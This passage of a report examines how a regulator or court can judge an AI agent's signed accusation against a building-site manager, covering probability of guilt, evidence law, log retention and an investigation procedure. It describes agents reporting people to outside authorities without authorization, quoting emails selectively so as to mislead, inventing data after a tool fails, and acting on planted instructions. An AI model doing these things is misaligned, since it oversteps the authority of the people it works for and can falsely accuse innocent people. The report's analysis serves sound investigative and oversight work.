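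(0.001 × 0.5) / (0.001 × 0.5 + 0.999 × 0.002) ≈ 0.20

Authentication removes about 300 of the 500 false cases, leaving 50 guilty managers and 200 innocent ones. This more than doubles the probability of guilt, but four out of five people with an authenticated document against them are still innocent.

The result changes a great deal with the inputs:

| Assumption changed | Before authentication | After authentication |
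|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 20% |
| One manager in 100 is guilty | 50% | 72% |
| One manager in 10,000 is guilty | 1% | 2% |
| The chance of finding a document on a guilty manager is 0.1 | 2% | 5% |
| Authentication rules out 0.001 of the 0.005 | 9% | 11% |
| Authentication rules out 0.0045 of the 0.005 | 9% | 50% |

The share of managers who are guilty matters most over this range, and a regulator cannot learn it from the agent's log. The regulator might estimate it from inspections, or might already have a reason to suspect this firm, such as an earlier complaint.

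Using stronger cryptography to cut the chance of an undetected alteration from one in a million to one in a billion makes almost no difference, because the 0.002 for planted and misunderstood documents remains. The regulator can lower that figure only by investigating where the document came from and what it means.

The probability of guilt also depends on how widely the agent searched. Suppose the whole 0.005 comes from harmless documents that look bad. The agent reads 500 documents per manager, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of looking incriminating. If the agent reads 5,000 documents per manager instead, the chance of finding at least one such document on an innocent manager rises to about 0.05, and the probability of guilt falls from 9% to about 1%. Even if the wider search were certain to find a guilty manager's document, the probability would be only about 2%. The regulator should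 therefore ask how much the agent read before it found entry 3.

### Authentic excerpts and missing context

A genuine email can mislead when the messages around it are missing. Suppose the inspector wrote on 23 March, "My diary got soaked. Which day was I on site?" and the manager replied the next day, "Please date it 3 March." Someone who saw only the reply could take it for an order to falsify a document, when the manager may only have been supplying a date the inspector had lost.

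Someone could leave out the question deliberately, but the agent could also omit it without bad intent, because it chooses its search terms, which results to open and what to quote. An agent that suspects backdating may search for "certificate date" but not "diary" or "site visit". It is then more likely to find messages that fit its suspicion than messages that explain them.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, discusses an agent that discovers apparent fraud by its operator. It notes that Claude often has limited context and may not know whether suspicious activity has a legitimate business reason, whether other people are already aware of it, or whether someone is already investigating. Unlike an employee, Claude can't always gather more information or consult a trusted colleague before acting. It may also be the target of deception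 designed to trigger a harmful intervention, which is hard to detect from within a single conversation.

The constitution also counts selective emphasis and technically true statements as deception if they create a false impression. By this standard, an agent that knew about the inspector's question but quoted only the manager's reply would be deceiving the regulator, even though every word it quoted was authentic. But the constitution describes how Anthropic hopes its models will behave, and a regulator can't assume that a particular model behaved that way.

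A complete log can help here, because it shows the agent's search terms, the results and which of them the agent opened. If the agent opened only three of forty messages, the regulator can use the subject lines of the others to decide what to request. A message from the inspector headed "Diary", sent the day before the supposed order, would be an obvious first request.

The log can't list material the agent had no access to. A phone call, a conversation on the scaffold or a message on the manager's private phone leaves no gap in the log to show that it's missing. Even a regulator who has read every email in the mailbox doesn't know how much of the matter the two men settled by email.

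### Corroboration

The usual answer to these problems is to look for other evidence, which helps most when it comes from a source that the person behind the first document couldn't control.

In the worked example, the odds of guilt after authentication were about 1 to 4. Suppose the regulator now obtains location records showing that the inspector's van was at the other end of the county all day on 3 March. The chance of such records might be 80% if the manager is guilty and 4% if he is innocent. The 4% includes the possibilities that the inspector came in another vehicle and that the manager was honestly mistaken about the date. The records are twenty times as likely if he is guilty, so the odds rise to about 5 to 1, a probability of 83%.

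A second email from the manager's account would add much less evidence than the first, and even ten such emails may be hardly better than one. A colleague who planted the first email could also have planted the second, so an innocent manager whose account contains the first is quite likely to have both.

Records can also have different writers and still depend on a single act. The agent's log, the mail host's records and the inspector's copy might agree about the email of 24 March, but all three would also exist if the foreman had sent it from the manager's computer. The regulator should therefore ask both who wrote each record and who could have caused it to exist.

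#### Who put the file there

The file host's access log can help show who uploaded the certificate. An upload late at night from a device the manager had never used would support a claim that someone else put it there. An upload from his own laptop during working hours would count against him, but less so if the laptop was unlocked in a shared office.

An ordinary-looking access log is weaker evidence than a suspicious one, because a colleague at the manager's desk or an intruder who controls his laptop leaves the same entries as the manager. The regulator should request these logs early, since hosting companies may keep them only briefly.

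#### Asking the accused

The manager may be the only person who knows about the phone call or the soaked diary. If he mentions them, the regulator can ask the inspector separately, obtain the phone company's record of the call and look at the diary. The agent can't see any of these sources, and the regulator might never think to check them without the manager's answer.

If the manager is guilty, he may respond to questioning by lying, warning the inspector or destroying evidence. A tamper-evident log reduces this risk, because he can't change the eight entries afterwards without being detected. The regulator should still secure other evidence before questioning him, such as the inspector's phone and the van's location records. Even a lie can be useful, because the regulator can check the claims in it.

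#### The value of ruling out invention

Showing that the agent did not make up its evidence is still very useful, though how useful depends on the most likely source of false accusations. If most false reports come from agents that invent data after a tool fails, a log removes most of them, as in the last row of the table, where the probability of guilt rises from 9% to 50%. The log removes far fewer false reports if the firm has an enemy who knows how its agent works.

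The log also lets a recipient immediately reject a report whose claim has no input behind it, like the Philadelphia tip, without investigating passwords or motives. When the inputs are genuine, the manager can't dismiss the matter by saying that the AI made it up. He has to explain an actual email, which is a fairer basis for questions than an agent's summary of it.

### Whether a signed log makes a false accusation more convincing

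Recipients may take "verified" to mean "true", but none of the experiments with agents' logs measured whether they do. The closest findings are about how people respond to other technical evidence.

Thompson and Newman (2015), in *Lay Understanding of Forensic Statistics*, asked 541 people recruited online to judge a hypothetical criminal case. An expert testified that either DNA or a shoeprint linked the defendant to the crime. The expert described the strength of the evidence as the chance that a random person would match, as a ratio of two probabilities, or in words such as "strong support". The participants also estimated how likely it was that an innocent person would be incriminated by coincidence, laboratory error or planted evidence.

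Participants' verdicts depended on the strength of the DNA evidence however the expert explained it. With shoeprints, the strength mattered only when the expert gave the chance of a random match. The weight participants gave DNA was consistent with their own estimates of the three risks, but they gave shoeprints less weight than their estimates implied. A technique's reputation therefore seems to matter as well as the numbers. A signed log could strongly influence recipients who think of cryptography as they think of DNA, but those who find cryptography as unfamiliar as shoeprint comparison may undervalue the log.

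Many participants also misinterpreted the expert. When people hear that one person in a million would match a sample, some conclude that there is only a one in a million chance that it came from someone other than the person who matched. But in a country of over 300 million, about 300 people could match. The recipient of an agent's report could make a similar mistake, hearing that there is practically no chance that anyone altered the log and concluding that there is practically no chance that the manager is innocent.

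In an earlier experiment that Thompson and Newman describe, people from a jury pool considered a DNA match with a one in a trillion chance of being a coincidence. When the risk of a laboratory error was high, they gave the match more weight than they should have. The tiny probability may have distracted them from the larger risk. The tiny chance that two files share a hash could likewise distract someone from considering who knew the manager's password.

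These findings are only suggestive, because participants judged human experts in an imaginary trial, and compliance officers who handle complaints every week may be more careful. A direct test would give such officers the same false accusation with and without a signed log, and measure how many believed it and what they checked next.

Warnings may help if they are specific. Breitinger and colleagues point out that people tend to check an automated result less carefully than their own work, although they did not test this themselves. When they scored their attacks, they counted a warning from the model as a defence only if it directed the examiner to the actual error. By that standard, "there may be an innocent explanation" would be of little help to the manager. A more useful warning would be "I opened three of the forty messages, and I do not know when the inspector visited the site", because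 the regulator would then know what to find out.

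## How courts and reporting offices can use these records

The safety regulator can open an investigation on fairly weak evidence, because the rules of evidence mainly control what a court may hear. But if the case against the manager goes to trial, someone will have to persuade the court to admit the log. That is easier if the regulator has handled the records as possible trial evidence from the day the report arrived.

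### Authentication in US federal courts

Courts distinguish between *authentication*, which means showing that an item is what a party says it is, and proof that its content is true. Rule 901(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, printed in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Article IX. Authentication and Identification* (2011), sets a low threshold for authentication. The party offering an item needs only enough evidence for a jury to find that it is what the party claims, and the jury can still conclude that it is a forgery.

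The evidence a party needs therefore depends on what it claims. A prosecutor who offers the eight entries as "the log that the firm's harness wrote on 2 April" could probably authenticate them with a matching checkpoint and a witness who knows the software. To offer entry 3 as "an email the manager wrote", the prosecutor needs evidence that the manager wrote it, such as the mail host's records or a reply from the inspector.

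Since 2017 a party has been able to authenticate many computer records with a written certificate instead of a live witness:

- Rule 902(13) covers records that an electronic system generates. A qualified person certifies that the system produces an accurate result. The supplier of the harness might do this for the log.
- Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device or file. A qualified person certifies that the copy matches the original, usually by comparing hashes. A forensic examiner might do this for the certificate PDF.

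The other side must receive notice and can challenge the certificate. It can also accept that a record is authentic but dispute its contents. Certifying computer output "does not preclude an objection that the information produced is unreliable", according to an official note quoted in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026). Judge Furman chairs the committee, which drafts changes to these rules.

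One of the examples in Rule 901 blurs this distinction because it lets a party authenticate a system's output with evidence that the system "produces an accurate result". *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* discusses the complaint that this wording confuses authentication with reliability, and a warning that repealing the example could make simple machine records harder to authenticate.

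### Hearsay and statements by machines

*Hearsay* is a statement made outside the trial that a party offers to prove that the statement is true. Courts generally exclude it, with many exceptions, because the other side can't cross-examine whoever made it. The federal definition covers only statements by people, so a US court would probably treat the entries in the building firm's log differently:

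| Entry | Whose statement it is | Likely treatment if the manager is on trial |
|---|---|---|
| 3, the email | The manager's, if he wrote it | Not hearsay, because a party's own statement can be used against that party |
| 5, the certificate | The inspector's | Not hearsay if the prosecutor offers it only to show which date it bears |
| 7, the register page | The register's staff | The prosecutor would need testimony or a certificate that a diligent search found no record |
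| 8, the accusation | An AI model's | No rule clearly covers it |

For entry 7, a register official would be a much better witness than the agent, which loaded one page.

Entry 8 falls into a gap in evidence law that Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, describes in an abstract published on Legal Theory Blog (*Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, 2026). He writes that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant was guilty. He proposes extending the definition of hearsay to statements by AI, so that courts could use the existing hearsay exceptions to decide which statements to admit.

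Furman reports that the committee considers hearsay law a poor fit, because its remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. However, Bellin's proposal seems sensible for an agent's accusation. The court would lose little by excluding entry 8, since it could still read the email and hear the inspector.

### Proposed Rule 707

The committee has instead considered treating AI output like expert testimony. Under Rule 702, an expert's opinion must rest on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. It is unclear whether the rule applies when no expert presents the output, as when an officer who merely "pressed the button" reports a facial recognition match. Proposed Rule 707 would apply the same standards in such cases.

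The public could comment on the proposal from August 2025 to February 2026. According to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the American Association for Justice objected that the rule could impose stricter standards on evidence that courts routinely admit, such as location data. In the building firm's case, those standards might have applied to the records of where the inspector's van was on 3 March.

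In May 2026 the committee narrowed the draft from "machine-generated" evidence to artificial intelligence, but did not advance it. The narrower draft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its output. In exceptional cases, a court could accept other proof, such as validation tests that show a low error rate. The draft note also suggests that courts consider which records a system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output. A countersigned log would help people reproduce or audit an agent's output, but nobody has measured how often agents' accusations are wrong.

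The rule might not apply to entry 8 anyway, because it covers only output that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it. Deciding whether a manager asked for a false date may not require an expert.

The committee heard from outside specialists on 15 October. According to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026), they had trouble distinguishing "AI-generated" conclusions from ordinary uses of software. On 3 November, Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules project. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) had estimated in May that any version of the rule was more than three years from taking effect. As of late 2026, Rule 707 is still a proposal and may never become law.

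#### Claims that AI faked the evidence

The committee is also keeping in reserve a draft Rule 901(c) on AI forgeries. Under it, a party who claims that generative AI fabricated an item would first have to present enough evidence to support that claim. The party offering the item would then have to show that it is more likely than not authentic, a higher standard than usual. In a survey of 931 judges, only 15 reported having dealt with such a challenge.

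Under this draft rule, the manager could not make the prosecutor prove that entry 3 is genuine just by saying that AI can write emails. But the rule would not apply if he claimed that a colleague had typed the email by hand, even though that may be the more likely way to plant an email in a small firm.

Canadian courts have rejected unsupported claims of AI fakery. Blakes' *When The Evidence Is The Suspect* (2026) describes *R. v. Flett*, in which the accused argued that Snapchat videos of them with a handgun might be deepfakes. The court found that the accused had only raised the "spectre of AI", and relied in part on testimony that the people in the videos looked as the accused did at the time of arrest.

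According to Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026), a committee in Ontario has proposed that parties who rely on AI-generated evidence in civil cases disclose the system, its training methods and the prompts. The proposal was awaiting approval in November 2026. The prompts would be particularly useful when an agent has accused someone, since an instruction to "act boldly" or a colleague's leading question could explain why the agent sent the accusation.

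### Signatures and timestamps under EU law

EU law gives some cryptographic records more weight than the US rules do. Under the eIDAS regulation, which governs electronic signatures and related services, a court can't reject a signature or timestamp as evidence just because it is electronic. The regulation gives additional legal effect to *qualified* services, whose providers national authorities supervise:

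- A qualified electronic signature has the same legal effect as a handwritten one.
- A qualified electronic seal, the equivalent for an organization, creates a presumption that the data are unaltered and come from that organization.
- A qualified timestamp creates a presumption that its date and time are accurate and that the data have not changed since.
- A qualified electronic ledger, which a 2024 amendment added, creates a presumption about the order and integrity of its entries.

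Suppose the building firm is in an EU country and its harness obtained a qualified timestamp for the log on the evening of 2 April. If the manager claimed that someone had rewritten the log in May, the court would presume the timestamp was correct unless he produced evidence against it. A countersignature from an ordinary witness service could also persuade a court, but it would not create this presumption.

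None of these presumptions covers whether the content is true.

### What the law requires operators to log

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Under a 2026 amendment, this requirement applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I, such as machinery and lifts.

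The building firm's agent probably isn't a high-risk system, because it only assembles papers. It probably would be if the owners had deployed it to monitor the manager's behavior at work, since Annex III includes systems that monitor employees. The annex also includes AI that police use to evaluate the reliability of evidence, so software that helped detectives assess the agent's report might also have to keep logs.

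Zhao points out that Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a particular claim. Its stated purposes are to identify risks and to monitor how systems operate. A log could comply with the article without including an outside checkpoint or the raw headers of an email, both of which the regulator might need to assess the accusation.

ISO/IEC 24970, a technical standard on logging for AI systems that was still a draft in 2025, could fill in some of the detail. Its published scope covers common capabilities, requirements and an information model for recording events. The standard could make logs from different suppliers easier to compare, but a common format doesn't make the firm's log independent of the firm.

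### Access to the log

#### Retention and compelled disclosure

The firm may own the log and the manager may control it, so how the recipient can get access depends on who the recipient is. A regulator or the police can often compel disclosure. A company's compliance office can usually search the company's own systems, but not the inspector's mailbox. A journalist or a hotline for agents can only ask for the log.

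Records can disappear before anyone asks for them. Under the AI Act, companies must normally keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months, and authorities can request them. If the firm kept a log from 2 April for only the minimum period, the log could be gone in October. Records that the AI Act doesn't cover, such as the model provider's copies, may disappear sooner.

The recipient should therefore ask for the records to be preserved before arguing about access to them. US authorities can require an email provider to preserve its existing records for 90 days, renewable for another 90, while they seek a warrant or court order for the contents.

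Parties to a federal civil case must also preserve relevant electronic records once they should expect litigation. If a party loses records that can't be replaced, the court may order measures to repair the harm. But the court can tell the jury to presume the lost records were unfavorable to that party only if it finds that the party intended to deprive the other side of them. A firm whose software deletes logs automatically could easily lose them without that intent.

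#### Other people's data and human sources

Entry 2 records a mailbox search, and the forty messages it returned may include a roofer's sick note or an employee's request for an advance on his pay. With a Merkle proof, the firm can disclose one entry without the others. Removing a name inside an entry is harder, because it changes the entry's hash. The harness can avoid this problem by hashing the sender, date and text separately, so that the regulator can still verify the rest of an entry when one part is withheld.

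A detailed log can also reveal someone's identity. Suppose a foreman had told the agent, "Check the scaffold certificate, he never came on the 3rd." The message would probably identify the foreman to the manager even with his name deleted, because few people knew about the visit. The EU's Whistleblower Protection Directive requires offices that receive reports to keep confidential a reporting person's identity and any details that could reveal it. The directive also protects the accused's right to be heard and to see the file, so the office may have to choose between showing the manager the log and protecting the foreman.

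In the scheme by Slavkovik and colleagues, the recipient replaces the source's identity with a pseudonym and stores the real identity in a vault. Only designated investigators can open the vault, and the system records each access. The pseudonym does not protect a source whose own words reveal who they are. Slavkovik and colleagues do not settle whether the directive protects people who have an agent report for them.

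Redaction can hurt the accused. The inspector's email about his soaked diary contains private information and doesn't mention a certificate, so a hurried clerk might remove it. The manager would then lose the message that best explains his reply. Neither the firm nor the accuser should choose what to remove. An independent person could make the redactions, keep the sealed original and list each removal with the reason. If the manager objects, his lawyer could inspect the original under a duty of confidentiality.

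#### Escrow with an outside custodian

An operator could deposit encrypted copies of its logs with a custodian before any dispute arises. The main question is who holds the key. If the firm has it, the manager can refuse to use it. If the custodian has it, the privacy of the firm's mail depends on the custodian's honesty and security.

A standard cryptographic method can divide the key into three shares, any two of which open the log. The firm, the custodian and an independent lawyer could each hold one. The firm's manager couldn't block access if the other two agreed, and the custodian couldn't read the log alone. But the custodian and the lawyer could together open it without good reason, so their contract should specify when they may do so, for example on a court order.

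Escrow also creates another store of sensitive data that someone could break into. The custodian could delete logs after a fixed period unless they are on hold because of a report.

### What developers tell their models about reporting

In its 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic tells the model to basically rule out unauthorized whistleblowing for now. The company accepts that reporting severe misconduct to an outside party could in principle be right once Claude has exhausted other options. In practice, though, it thinks that Claude's judgment isn't yet good enough, that mistakes could do serious harm, and that society hasn't set up support for such reports. It acknowledges that Claude may therefore sometimes do less than an exemplary human professional would.

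Claude can still raise concerns in the conversation, propose alternatives, ask for further authorization or decline to take part. It can also report through a designated channel if someone with the authority has allowed it. Under this policy, the building firm's agent could have asked the manager about the date or refused to file the certificate, but should not have written to the regulator.

Similarly, the late 2025 editions of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for its models, prohibit a model from giving itself the goal of enforcing law or morality, for example by whistleblowing.

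Slavkovik and colleagues argue that agents should be able to report. Designers can't foresee every situation in which following the rules causes harm, and companies know far more about what their products do than users can find out. For example, researchers have found that websites collected data without valid consent despite clear regulation. An agent in the consent software could notify the company, then an auditor if nothing changed, and finally users and regulators.

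They also list objections. Companies have little reason to pay for such a feature, attackers could exploit it to extract confidential information, and the law doesn't settle who is liable for a wrongful report. They favor very strong privacy protection in private homes, even though an agent there might overhear a serious crime.

Like Anthropic, Slavkovik and colleagues want agents to use only authorized channels. In their scheme, an agent reports first to internal compliance and may go directly to an independent auditor or a regulator only in urgent cases. The two positions differ mainly on who can authorize a channel. Anthropic leaves this to the people the agent works for, who may include the wrongdoer. A regulator could create a channel that the wrongdoer can't close, but the regulator might then receive more false accusations.

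The scheme doesn't cover reports about users. Applied by analogy, it would have sent the building firm's agent first to one of the owners or the safety officer, because a document for a finished job is hardly urgent.

Under these policies, a Claude model that reported the manager without authorization would be acting against its developer's instructions. If a report appears to be of this kind, the regulator should ask whether an operator did authorize it, whether planted text prompted it, or whether a person wrote it and signed it with the model's name. The accusation could be true in any of these cases.

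### A procedure for the recipient

The regulator could handle the report about the manager as follows:

1. **Preserve.** Save the message as it arrived, hash it and obtain an outside timestamp. Ask the mail host, the file host, the register and the model provider to keep their records before contacting the firm, then secure the log and the original PDF.
2. **Verify.** Compare the log with any checkpoint held outside the firm, and check the signatures. Find the input behind each factual claim in entry 8, and ask for the system prompt and the harness's known faults.
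3. **Seek independent records.** Get the inspector's copy of the email, ask the register's staff to search for a mistyped number, and request the van's location records.
4. **Test for planting.** List who could write to the mailbox and the shared files. Search the text the model received for instructions, check who uploaded the PDF, and copy the manager's disk if there are signs of an intruder.
5. **Hear the accused.** Show the manager the documents as well as the allegation, give him time to answer, and check his account with the inspector separately.
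6. **Decide.** Reach a separate finding on each claim.

Much of this is established practice. Investigators have long preserved and hashed digital evidence, and the standard ISO/IEC 27037 gives guidance on collecting it. Auditors already distinguish whether recorded events happened from whether every event was recorded, a distinction Zhao takes from the auditing standard ISA 315. Blakes cites two more Canadian cases in which courts assessed disputed digital evidence against the surrounding facts. Hearing the accused is a basic requirement of a fair procedure.

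Regulators have little experience with the newer parts of the procedure, which are checking what reached the model, searching for text aimed at it and interpreting a replay. They may need outside specialists for these, but any competent investigator can do the older parts, such as telephoning the inspector. Nobody has tested the whole procedure on accusations by agents.

Suppose the investigation produces these findings:

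| Claim | Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reviewed the manager's correspondence | The log and the mail host's records show that it opened three of forty messages | Contradicted |
| The manager asked for the date 3 March | The inspector has a signed copy, and the manager confirms that he wrote it | Supported |
| The register has no certificate for the job | Staff found it under a number with two digits swapped | Contradicted |
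| The inspector did not visit on 3 March | The diary is unreadable, and the van's location records no longer exist | Cannot be decided |

The accusation of backdating depends on the last claim, so it can't be decided either. The email is genuine, but an innocent manager could have written the same email, so the regulator shouldn't call the accusation "partly confirmed".

A court has to reach a verdict at the end of a trial. If the evidence leaves the matter open, the side with the burden of proof loses, so a prosecutor with these findings should expect an acquittal. The regulator can close the case without a finding against the manager and name the missing records. If a backup of the van's location data turns up later, the regulator will know which question it could use the data to answer.
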